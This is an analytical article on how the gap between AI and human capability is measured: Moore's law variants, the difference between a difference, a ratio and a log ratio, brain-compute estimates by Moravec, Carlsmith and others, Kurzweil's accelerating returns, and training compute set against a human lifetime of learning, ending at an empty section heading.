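# Whether the gap between AI and human capability grows super-linearly, and how it has been measured against Moore's law

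## What it means for a gap to grow super-linearly

The gap between artificial intelligence (AI) and human capability is the difference between what machines and people can do, expressed as a number. Researchers have tried to measure it in many ways. Some compare the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs each second with estimates for the brain. Others use test scores or the length of the tasks an AI system can finish. With measurements from several years, researchers can calculate how fast the gap is changing. They usually compare that rate with the pace of improvement in computer hardware, often referred to as Moore's law.

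Writers say that the gap grows super-linearly, that AI outpaces Moore's law, or that progress is faster than exponential. These claims sound alike but differ greatly in strength. Super-linear growth is the weakest, since the balance of any savings account that pays compound interest also grows super-linearly.

### Moore's law and its variants

Moore's law began as an argument about manufacturing cost. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Gordon Moore (1965) explained that adding components to a chip lowers the cost per component, because the cost of the silicon and package is spread over more of them, until so many chips come out defective that the cost per component rises again. The number of components per chip that minimized this cost was about 50 in 1965. Moore estimated that this number had been doubling every year, saw no reason for this to change for at least ten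 years, and predicted that it would reach 65,000 by 1975.

Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, broke the growth since 1959 into its sources. Larger chips had contributed a factor of about 20 and finer lines a factor of about 32, which multiply to 640, but annual doubling required about 65,000. Moore attributed the remaining factor of 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", which mostly meant that engineers had learned to waste less of the chip's surface. He thought such improvements could contribute at most another factor of four, so he expected the doubling to slow to about once every two years by the end of the decade. Moore's law now usually refers to this slower rate, with transistor counts doubling every two years, or growing by a factor of about 1.41 a year.

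The wording of Moore's law kept changing afterwards. Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, notes that by 1975 Moore himself had switched from describing the cheapest chips to describing the most complex ones. In the 1980s people began to quote a doubling of transistors every 18 months, then a doubling of processor power every 18 months, and by the end of the 1990s a doubling of the computing power available at a fixed cost. Tuomi concludes that the law never held in any of its common forms. That seems too strong for the version in which transistor counts double every two years. Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts* gives an average of 2,308 transistors per microprocessor in 1971 and 58.2 billion in 2021, a doubling every 2.03 years. Tuomi's criticism fits the 18-month versions better, some of which replaced transistor counts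 with speed or value for money.

A transistor count measures neither speed nor cost. For several decades the distinction hardly mattered because smaller transistors were also faster and drew less power, a rule named after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. Chris Mack, a specialist in printing chip patterns, explains in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* that the rule reached its limit in the early 2000s, when transistors had become small enough to leak current even when switched off. From then on, manufacturers shrank them mainly to make them cheaper.

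Hardware price-performance, the computing operations per second that a dollar buys, matters more to someone paying for AI. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) measures it in FLOP/s per inflation-adjusted dollar, using each chip's theoretical peak performance. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The research group Epoch AI estimates that price-performance for AI chips has recently grown about 49% a year. That is close to the transistor rate, but the two can diverge.

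Comparisons of AI with Moore's law use different baselines. Marcus Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) describes computing power as doubling every 1.5 years, while *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes the efficiency of microprocessors as doubling every two years. Over ten years, doubling every 1.5 years gives a factor of about 100, while doubling every two years gives a factor of 32.

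Whether Moore's law is taken as an 18-month or a two-year doubling makes little difference when the AI trend is very steep. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes an estimate that the computation in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, where an 18-month doubling would have yielded 12-fold growth and a two-year doubling about 6-fold. The choice matters more for slower trends. Something that grows by a factor of 1.5 a year outpaces a two-year doubling (1.41 a year) but falls behind an 18-month one (1.59 a year), so whether it beats Moore's law depends on which doubling period is used.

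### Three ways to state a gap, and four ways for it to grow

If A is the machine's value on some measure and H is the human value, the gap can be the difference, A − H; the ratio, A / H; or the log ratio, log(A / H). In base 2, the log ratio is the number of times H must double to reach A, so it is 3 when the machine has eight times the human value and −3 when it has an eighth.

A difference between two measurements is meaningful only if a unit represents the same amount everywhere on the scale. A ratio requires that zero mean none of the quantity being measured, as it does for operations per second and hours of work. Degrees Celsius and many test scores lack such a zero, so a score of 140 on such a test doesn't show that a model is twice as capable as one scoring 70.

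As for growth, a quantity grows linearly if equal periods add equal amounts, and super-linearly if equal periods add ever larger amounts. The sequence 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 is super-linear, since the steps are 1, 3, 5 and 7, even though its growth in percentage terms keeps falling. Exponential growth is the special case in which equal periods multiply the quantity by the same factor:

A(t) = A(0) × 2^(t/T)

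Exponential growth has a fixed doubling time, T, which is two years for Moore's law. In faster-than-exponential growth, T shrinks over time. In the extreme form, hyperbolic growth, the formula gives an infinite value at a finite date.

A chart with a logarithmic vertical axis makes these forms easy to tell apart. Exponential growth appears as a straight line, as Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) explains for Moore's 1965 graph. Faster-than-exponential growth bends upwards. The squares above bend downwards, even though they grow super-linearly. On an ordinary axis they all curve upwards, and readers cannot reliably tell them apart by eye.

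### A worked example

Suppose human capacity is fixed at 1, while a machine's capacity starts at 1/1024 and doubles every two years, the pace of Moore's law.

| Year | Machine value A (also the ratio A / H, as H = 1) | Difference A − H | Log ratio, in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/1024 | −0.999 | −10 |
| 10 | 1/32 | −0.969 | −5 |
| 18 | 1/2 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 20 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 22 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
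| 24 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 26 | 8 | 7 | 3 |

The machine matches the human level in year 20. In years 22, 24 and 26, it exceeds that level by 1, 3 and 7 times the human level. Each two-year period adds twice as much as the one before, so the difference grows super-linearly. The machine's growth rate is constant throughout, however, so the log ratio rises linearly, by one doubling every two years.

Before year 20 the gap is closing, and the choice of measure matters even more. By year 10 the machine has closed 3% of the original difference but half of the log ratio. The difference barely changes for the first decade, and then half of the original difference disappears between years 18 and 20, which could easily be mistaken for a breakthrough.

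The estimate of human capability, H, affects when the machine reaches human level but not how fast the log ratio grows. If H is 10 rather than the assumed 1, the machine catches up about 6.6 years later, and the log ratio still rises by one doubling every two years. This helps because estimates of human capacity are often uncertain by a factor of ten or more. It holds only if H is constant, though. If a machine at 2 and a human institution at 1 both double every two years, the difference grows from 1 to 2, 4 and 8 while the ratio stays at 2, so whether the gap is growing depends on which of the two is measured.

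Two other machines illustrate the stronger claims. The first also starts at 1/1024 but doubles every six months, which is much faster than Moore's law but still exponential. It reaches human level in year 5, and two years later its lead is 15, compared with a lead of 1 for the Moore's law machine two years after it reached human level. The second machine is the only one of the three that grows faster than exponentially. Its first doubling takes two years, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. It reaches human level after about 13 years, and in theory its value passes every limit before year 20.

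### What evidence each claim needs

A gap grows super-linearly if it widens by more in each period than in the one before. Any exponential growth in machine performance, however slow, meets this standard once the machine is ahead of a fixed human value. Showing such growth requires a scale on which a unit means the same thing at the top as at the bottom. Operations per second easily meets that requirement, but a scale for "capability" or "intelligence" has to be defended, because stretching or compressing it can turn a straight line into a curve, or the reverse.

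"Faster than Moore's law" is a claim about a rate, so it does not require a human value. If the human value H is fixed, the log of A/H grows at the same rate as log A. The claim does require a growth rate for the AI quantity with its margin of error, a stated baseline (a factor of 1.41 a year for transistors, or the measured figure for price-performance), and figures for both over the same years. The two quantities must also be comparable. For example, if a company doubles its spending on chips every year, its total computing power will grow faster than Moore's law even if the chips never improve.

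Faster-than-exponential growth is the strong claim, and it requires a doubling time that keeps shrinking over a series long enough to show it. The accelerating machine above takes 6.9 years to complete its first four doublings, while one on Moore's law takes 8, and noisy data could hide that difference. A single change of pace is not enough either. A quantity that doubles every year until some date and every six months after that has followed one exponential and then a steeper one. A steadily shrinking doubling time would look similar for a while, and only further data can separate the two. A curve that is faster than exponential in one unit can also be a plain exponential in another.

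### The claims as people have made them

In *From AGI to ASI*, a report on how AI might develop after it reaches human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) suggest that in the recent past "capabilities have grown super-linearly with respect to time". They base this on the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which found accelerating performance and saturation across many benchmarks, the field's standard test sets.

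This is the weak claim, and it concerns capabilities rather than a gap. For a system that is still behind people, it would mean that the shortfall is closing at an increasing rate. A score that cannot exceed 100% tends to trace an S-shaped curve over time, and the lower half of every S-curve is super-linear, so the evidence is weaker than it may appear. A few lines later, Genewein and colleagues also use "super-linear" to describe growth with respect to computation rather than time. They say that scaling laws, the fitted curves that relate a model's performance to the computation behind it, show a super-linear phase and then a plateau. Since computation has itself been growing exponentially, performance could rise less than proportionally with computation and still rise super-linearly with time.

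Genewein and colleagues think future AI progress could be linear, exponential, "or anything in-between". If computation grows exponentially, progress is linear when each equal step in capability takes ever more computation, and exponential when capability rises in proportion to computation. They consider faster-than-exponential growth only for the case in which AI speeds up AI research.

The same report also compares growth rates with Moore's law, by which the researchers mean growth in compute per dollar, about 1.5 times a year. They multiply this by growth in investment (2.5 times) and in the efficiency of algorithms (3 times), get 11.25, and round it down to 10 times a year for what they call effective compute. This product outpaces Moore's law as long as investment and algorithmic efficiency grow at all, because Moore's law is one of its factors. They also describe the gain from algorithms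 as about twice the rate of Moore's law, which fits the yearly factors of 3 and 1.5. The ratio depends on the measure, however, and in doublings per year the gain from algorithms is 2.7 times as fast.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) compares the doubling times of several AI measures with Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. The computation used to train leading models doubled every 5 to 6 months between 2010 and 2024. The difficulty of the tasks that models can complete doubles every 7 months, and the smallest model able to solve a given hard problem halves in size every 3 months. If these figures are correct, all of these rates are much faster than Moore's law.

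The chart cannot show any acceleration, because O'Neill and colleagues got each doubling time by fitting an exponential curve to the data, and an exponential has a constant doubling time by definition. The chart also plots no value for humans. In the text, O'Neill and colleagues go further and describe the 7-month doubling as AI systems becoming "over three times more capable each year". The arithmetic is correct for the plotted quantity, task difficulty at an 80% success rate. Treating that quantity as capability is an extra assumption, and they leave open whether the trend applies to real-world tasks.

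The difficulty about units arose in an online exchange about AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act as their developers intend. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had written the essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. A commenter objected that each well-behaved model could help align its successor, because the successor would be only slightly smarter. Hubinger answered that progress is smooth but exponential, so each step between models is larger than the last in linear terms.

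He also claims that the gap between two machines grows super-linearly. In the worked example, models that appear in years 22, 24, 26 and 28 have the values 2, 4, 8 and 16. Each value is twice the one before, and the gaps between successive models are 2, 4 and 8.

Another participant asked what the units were, and why one shouldn't take the logarithm, call that capability, and say that progress is linear and the steps are equal. Scores that combine many benchmarks had been rising in roughly a straight line. Hubinger agreed that the measurement was tricky, and pointed to the length of tasks that models can complete and to revenue from AI, both of which had grown exponentially.

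Which description is right depends on what makes a new model hard to supervise, since both fit the same data. If the difficulty rises by the same amount with each doubling of the work that a model does unsupervised, the logarithm is the right scale and the steps are equal. If it rises by the same amount with each additional hour of that work, Hubinger is right and every new model is harder to check than the last by a growing margin.

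## Computers measured against the processing power of the brain

The oldest way to put a number on the gap compares hardware with hardware. An estimate of the operations a brain performs each second serves as the human value H, and a computer's speed as the machine value A. The shortfall in doublings, multiplied by the doubling time, T, turns the gap into years:

years to parity = log₂(H / A) × T

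The arithmetic is easy, and most of the disagreement is about H, for which published estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred billion, and about whether matching the brain in operations would mean much.

### Moravec's estimate of 1976

Hans Moravec concluded while working on computer vision under the AI pioneer John McCarthy that the field lacked computing power. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) tried to estimate the shortfall.

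Moravec began with the eye, which handles around ten images a second and has about a million fibers in its optic nerve. He took the visual cortex to be a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation on an image, such as subtracting the local average. He therefore estimated that the visual system performs a thousand such operations on each image, or 10,000 a second, each covering a million points.

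For comparison he used the PDP-10, a common computer in AI laboratories at the time. Even with carefully handwritten code, it needed at least 10 seconds to apply a simple operation to a picture of 256 by 256 points, about a sixteenth of a million. A million-point image would take 160 seconds, so the machine was too slow by a factor of 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million.

Moravec then cut this to 100,000, because a general-purpose computer doesn't have to apply every operation to every part of every picture. He also pointed out that writing the same procedures in interpreted Lisp, a language popular in AI, would raise the number of PDP-10s needed by a factor of 10 to 100, while rebuilding their components into circuits for this one task would lower it greatly. The machine value is therefore less definite than a catalog speed suggests.

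Moravec's second estimate used information theory, measuring computing power as the number of bits needed each second to specify which state a system enters next. In one microsecond, a PDP-10 could execute one of 2⁵ instructions on one of 2⁴ registers and one of 2¹⁸ memory locations, which gives 27 bits per microsecond, or 27 million bits a second. Moravec reduced this to 8.5 million because many orderings of the same instructions have the same outcome. For the brain, he assumed 40 billion neurons that each either fire or stay silent every millisecond, which gives 40 trillion bits a second. He put the ratio of the brain's power to the PDP-10's at about a million, although the reduced figure gives 4.7 million.

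The two results agree less well than they seem to. The factor of 1.6 million covers vision alone and the second estimate covers the whole brain, so if both were right, vision would take up nearly all of the brain. With the lower figure of 100,000, vision would take up perhaps a tenth of the brain or less, which is more believable. The bit count also assumes that every neuron can change state independently every millisecond, so it is an upper limit on what the brain does.

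### Turning the ratio into years

A factor of 1.6 million is about 20.6 doublings. If computing power doubles every two years, as in Moore's law, computers would take about 41 years to make up the difference, from 1976 to 2017. If it doubles every 18 months, they would take 31 years, until 2007.

Moravec thought a decade could be enough. In his price data, the cost of an electronic function fell tenfold every five years, or a doubling of value for money every 18 months. He expected a hundredfold fall over the next five years, as microprocessors went into mass production, and a further tenfold fall over the five after that. These falls would supply half of the 20 doublings, and buying more hardware would supply the other half. About $1,000 would already buy a machine somewhat weaker than a PDP-10, so a million dollars would buy a thousand of them, and ten years later the same sum should buy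 the equivalent of a million.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reported that general computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to an individual AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS (one million instructions per second). Research groups had multiplied and their budgets had shrunk, so they used the gains of Moore's law to buy cheaper machines rather than faster ones. As a result, the gap between the brain and the computers running AI programs hardly narrowed for thirty years. After 1990, the power available to these programs doubled every year, faster than Moore's law, and reached 500 MIPS by 1998.

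The conversion therefore requires choosing whose computer to count. In Hanson and Moravec (1998), an exchange about the 1998 paper, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether progress depended on the median researcher's machine or on the largest machine anyone had. He noted that if the median mattered, giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing all the others could speed up AI.

Nor can a conversion of this kind show that AI outpaces Moore's law, because it takes Moore's law as the machine's growth rate.

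### From the retina to the whole brain

By 1998 Moravec had made a more careful calculation. He based it on the retina because neuroscientists understand it unusually well and because robot vision programs perform similar work. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1 million × 10 instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimeters, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying 1,000 MIPS by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second, for the whole brain.

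Most of the uncertainty comes from the last multiplication. The paper gives the retina about 100 million neurons and the brain about 100 billion, so scaling by neuron count would have given a factor of 1,000 and an estimate of only 10¹² instructions a second for the brain. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, explains that he scaled by neuron count in the 1980s but switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina. The volume ratio is also imprecise. Moravec describes the retina as less than a centimeter square and half a millimeter thick, and at the upper limit of those dimensions, the brain would be 30,000 times as large as the retina.

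Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's processing power. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while examining 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS at chess, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and took the result as support for his estimate. The test is weak because nobody had measured that efficiency independently, and a tenth or a hundredth would have seemed just as plausible.

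Moravec estimated the growth rate by plotting how many MIPS $1,000 had bought since 1900. The doubling time fell from two years after the Second World War to 18 months in the 1980s and about 12 months in the late 1990s. He predicted that machines with 100 million MIPS would be cheap in the 2020s. AI programs had 500 MIPS in 1998, so reaching 100 million required a 200,000-fold increase, or 17.6 doublings. One doubling a year would close the gap by 2016, one every 18 months by 2024, and one every two years by 2033.

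Moravec's 2004 account shows that all the inputs to his forecasts changed. He raised his estimate of the brain's processing power from 10¹² operations a second in the early 1970s to 10¹³ in the mid-1980s and 10¹⁴ in the late 1990s. If computing power doubles every two years, that hundredfold rise adds 13 years to the forecast. He also stopped assuming a large budget. In 1974 he imagined a ten-year project on the scale of the Apollo program, costing a few billion dollars. By the mid-1980s he was forecasting that a $10,000 computer would match the brain in 2020 or 2030, and by the late 1990s that a $1,000 one would do so by about 2030.

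### How many operations a brain is worth

Two decades later, Joseph Carlsmith made a more thorough attempt to estimate H in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform the brain's cognitive tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods.

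The mechanistic method adds up the computation needed to model the brain's signaling in enough detail to reproduce its performance. For example, if the brain has 10¹⁴ synapses (connections between neurons), each synapse passes one signal a second, and modeling a signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the total is 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Carlsmith considers 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible.

Moravec's functional method estimates the brain's processing power by taking a part of the brain whose work a computer can already approximate and scaling up to the whole brain. Carlsmith gives this method less weight because researchers do not know exactly what the visual cortex computes, the retina may differ from the rest of the brain, and some recent neural network models of retinal cells suggest higher numbers than Moravec's.

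The limit method uses physics to set an upper bound on the brain's processing power. Under Landauer's principle, erasing a bit requires a minimum amount of energy, so the brain's power supply limits how many bits it can erase per second. Moravec had most of the elements of this method in 1976. He put the brain's power at 40 watts and the minimum energy at body temperature at about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, which allows about 10²² bits to be erased per second. The equivalent in FLOP/s depends on how many bits each operation must erase, and Carlsmith does not consider the method conclusive.

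The communication method uses the bandwidth between parts of the brain. Carlsmith discusses it only briefly and did not vet its estimates.

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough for the task, and puts the chance that it requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%. He is estimating how much computation would be enough, which is easier to show than the minimum needed. He does not claim that the brain itself performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

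Other surveys of the literature give far wider ranges. In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, Kendiukhov (2020) attributes to Anders Sandberg (2016) a range from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s, with a median of 10¹⁹. Its ends are 38 doublings apart, or 77 years of Moore's law.

Estimates vary partly because people are answering different questions. Moravec wanted programs that imitate the combined effect of about a thousand neurons, and he allowed only 1,000 instructions a second per neuron, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real one. Simulating the cells themselves, including their internal chemistry, would take vastly more instructions.

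The rest comes from not knowing which details matter. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet nobody has built a simulation that behaves like the worm across a wide range of conditions. Carlsmith found that experts respond to this uncertainty with different defaults. Some start from simple models that have had some success and ask for evidence that more detail is necessary, while others start from the full biology and ask for evidence that a simplification loses nothing.

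Carlsmith examined several mechanisms that simple models omit, and they seem unlikely to account for the highest estimates. The brain has about as many glia, its non-neuronal cells, as neurons. If each required as much computation as a neuron, they would roughly double the total, which is a small change given how widely the estimates range. Glia also use far less energy than neurons, which suggests they play a smaller role in computation. Neuropeptides, a class of large signaling molecules, act slowly, and a neuron may have to fire several hundred times to release a single packet of them.

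### A present-day chip against the estimates

Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022 and still in wide use, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. The table compares it with low, middle and high figures for the brain.

| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Origin | Chip divided by brain | Log ratio, in doublings | Years to parity at two years per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
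| 10¹³ | Carlsmith, low end of plausible range | 100 | 6.6 | already passed |
| 10¹⁴ | Moravec, 1998 | 10 | 3.3 | already passed |
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith, probably enough | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10¹⁷ | Carlsmith, high end of plausible range | 1/100 | −6.6 | 13 |
| 10¹⁹ | Sandberg's median, in Kendiukhov | 1/10,000 | −13.3 | 27 |
| 10²⁵ | Sandberg's maximum, in Kendiukhov | 1/10¹⁰ | −33.2 | 66 |

Newer chips are a few times faster, which adds only one or two doublings to every row. The choice of whose computer to count, which Hanson raised, makes a much larger difference. AI companies have already built clusters of 100,000 H100s. Such a cluster has a combined peak of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which exceeds every estimate in the table except the last.

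Kendiukhov treats the uncertainty about H, the brain's processing power, as manageable. If the Summit supercomputer performs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and the brain 10¹⁹, computers close the hundredfold gap in about ten years at an 18-month doubling. A tenfold error in H moves that date by only five years. This is correct, and it explains why forecasters with very different estimates of H could still name dates in the same century. But over Sandberg's whole range of estimates, the same calculation puts parity anywhere from well before Summit to 40 years after it.

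Comparisons of speed also leave out memory. Moravec estimated the brain's memory at 100 million megabytes, one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, and observed that computers had long carried about one megabyte for every MIPS. AI chips have broken that pattern. An H100 is ten times as fast as Moravec's estimate for the brain, but its 80 gigabytes are about 1/1,250 of the memory, a shortfall of ten doublings. Carlsmith warns that FLOP/s are often not the bottleneck, citing Eugene Izhikevich, who lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the connections in a brain simulation and had to regenerate them at every time step.

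### Model size and the Survival Game

The conversion into years also works for quantities other than speed. In *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error*, Zhan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) apply it to a model's size, measured by its number of adjustable parameters. Their test, the Survival Game, counts the wrong answers a system gives before the right one. They call a system "Autonomous" on a task if this count has a finite mean and variance, so that the system reliably finds the answer after a limited number of tries.

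Zhan and colleagues fit a power law, in which the frequency of x failures is proportional to x^−α. The mean is finite only if α exceeds 2 and the variance only if α exceeds 3, so 3 is the threshold. To test writing, they gave a model the beginning of a human-written text and counted how many words it ranked above the one the author had used next. Among Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, α rose with size, roughly along a straight line on a log-log plot.

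Extending that line to 3 gives about 10¹⁸ parameters for mathematics, law and coding, 10²¹ for harder specialist tasks such as writing scientific papers, and 10²⁶ for general text from the internet. Zhan and colleagues assume that the largest trainable model today has 10¹² parameters and that this limit doubles every 18 months. Reaching 10²⁶ would then take 46.5 doublings, or 70 years. Coding and mathematics would take 30 years. They give about 40 years for the specialist tasks, although their assumptions yield 45. If the limit doubled every two years instead, the estimate for general text would rise from 70 years to 93.

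The models tested span a factor of 144 in size, but these figures depend on extending the line more than a trillionfold beyond the largest of them. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that for several tasks the points already bend below the line at the upper end. They keep the straight line on the optimistic assumption that better training methods will restore the trend. If the bend is real, even the largest feasible model might not be enough.

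In other respects the estimate seems too pessimistic. The threshold of 3 is a statistical property, not a measured human score, and a person would also often fail to guess the next word of an arbitrary web page, because many continuations are reasonable and the test accepts only one. The projection also leaves out gains from better algorithms. Zhan and colleagues note that 10²⁶ parameters is 100,000 times the number of neurons in all human brains combined, but a parameter resembles a synapse more than a neuron. With 10¹⁴ synapses per brain and their round figure of 10¹⁰ people, the multiple falls to 100.

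### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

All of these conversions hold the doubling time constant. The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil argued that it shrinks. In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he described the integrated circuits behind Moore's law as the latest in a series of computing technologies, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Each technology took over when its predecessor could not be improved much further. Engineers used each generation of machines to design the next, and each generation's success attracted more investment. Kurzweil found that the number of calculations per second that $1,000 could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2000.

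Kendiukhov gives a simple equation with this behavior and links it to Kurzweil's empirical estimates. Suppose the growth rate of A is proportional to the logarithm of A:

dA/dt = k × A × ln A, which gives A(t) = e^(e^(c + kt))

Here the logarithm of A grows exponentially, so the doubling time of A halves each time ln A doubles. This growth is faster than exponential, but unlike hyperbolic growth, it does not reach infinity in finite time.

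Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second (100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections each, 200 calculations per connection), which is 200 times Moravec's figure. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023, and the equivalent of all human brains combined around 2049. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test (convincing people in conversation that it is human) by 2029, and that the "singularity", a transformation of human life by machine intelligence, would come in 2045.

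Kurzweil's hardware forecast for 2023 failed by a wide margin. Zhan and colleagues give the price of an H100 in early 2025 as $30,000, so $1,000 buys about 3.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, or 1/600 of what he expected. Using arithmetic with fewer than 16 bits or a cheaper gaming card improves the figure several times over, but not 600 times. Moravec's more modest forecast of 10¹⁴ operations a second for $1,000 by about 2030 looks much better, because it requires only another threefold improvement.

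The doubling time is more telling, because Kurzweil's law depends on it. Both he and Moravec put it at about 12 months at the end of the 1990s, and under Kurzweil's law it should now be well below that. In an earlier analysis of graphics processors sold between 2006 and 2021, Epoch AI found that FLOP/s per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. Its more recent figure for AI chips is growth of about 49% a year, or a doubling every 21 months. Both doubling times are longer than a year, and the difference between them is poor evidence of renewed acceleration because the two results cover different sets of chips.

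Growth did accelerate over the twentieth century. Moravec's chart shows a thousandfold gain between 1900 and 1940 and a millionfold gain between 1940 and 1980, so the average doubling time fell from four years to two. The doubling time stopped shrinking around the time that smaller transistors stopped bringing higher speed and lower power together. Since then, hardware price-performance appears to have grown at a steady exponential rate close to Moore's law.

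### Whether parity in operations matters

McCarthy rejected Moravec's argument in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He doubted that the ideas then current in AI would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec asked for. He also thought that existing computers could reach human level if someone programmed them well enough. On this view, researchers lacked the necessary understanding, and the ratio of 1.6 million was not a useful measure.

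Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI, made a related argument in the 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He observed that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that human-level AI must arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. Brains and computers use resources so differently that matching them on one quantity is little help in predicting when their abilities will match. The computation a task requires depends on the algorithm. A crude algorithm might need far more than the brain uses and a good one far less, and engineers cannot tell from the brain's figure which they will find first.

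The usual reply is that computing power, unlike wattage, has a record of predicting what AI systems can do. Moravec reported that machine vision needed 1 MIPS to follow a white line, 10 MIPS to track complex gray patches and 100 MIPS to follow a road. Programs that read printed text became good when ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS, and programs that could learn unusual typefaces from examples appeared after 100 MIPS. He wrote that chess programs reached world-champion level through a handful of good ideas and, above all, a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences they could explore. Zhan and colleagues, who are pessimistic about current methods, still found that performance improved fairly regularly with model size.

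Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, builds on the same idea and names Moravec's 1976 essay among its inspirations. In the model, the share of tasks that AI can perform rises with the effective compute available for training and running it. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were additional hardware, so the model includes part of what McCarthy and Yudkowsky asked for. However, the model assumes the link between computation and capability and does not test it independently.

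The record supports the claim that more computation brings more ability, but it does not establish that computers match human abilities when they reach the brain's operation count. Moravec's own numbers are evidence against any single point of parity. Deep Blue reached the top of human chess with a thirtieth of the processing power he estimated for the brain. He estimated that a computer would need 100 million MIPS to imitate the brain, but he rated a person's general-purpose calculating ability in arithmetic at less than a millionth of a MIPS. These two values of H differ by 14 orders of magnitude, or 93 years of Moore's law. A parity date calculated from the higher value is at most a rough guide to when hardware will stop limiting AI.

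Running a finished system also takes less computation than training it. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label one picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. A chip that matches the brain's speed can run a brain-like program only after someone has trained that program. The human counterpart of the computation used in training is the computation in a lifetime of learning.

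## Computation used to train AI compared with a human lifetime of learning

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) estimated that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied a brain speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, in line with Carlsmith's report, by a billion seconds. A billion seconds is about 32 years, roughly the time an intelligent person needs to get from infancy to peak productivity.

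10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

The human figure can be compared with a model's training compute, the total number of FLOP used to train it. Epoch AI lists the training run for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about 500 times the computation in a human lifetime of learning, a log ratio of about nine doublings. The table shows how the ratio has changed, using estimates from Epoch AI.

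| Model | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Human lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, an image classifier | September 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1/2,000,000 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 0.3 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 21 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 210 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 500 |

This gap has clearly grown super-linearly, with the difference going from 1.5 lifetimes in 2022 to 499 in 2025.

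The date when AI training first used more computation than a human lifetime of learning depends on the estimate for the brain, but most estimates put it in the past. Carlsmith's plausible range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s gives a lifetime total of 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP, and training Grok 4 took five times the upper end. Sandberg's median of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s gives 10²⁸ FLOP, which is 20 times what Grok 4 used.

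Figures for newer models are harder to find because developers disclose too little. By extrapolation, the largest training runs reached 3 or 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026 if they kept growing four- or fivefold a year after Grok 4. For some closed models, Epoch AI infers training compute from benchmark scores. These estimates help count large models, but using them to argue that more compute improves performance would be circular, because they already assume it does.

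### Why 500 lifetimes were not enough

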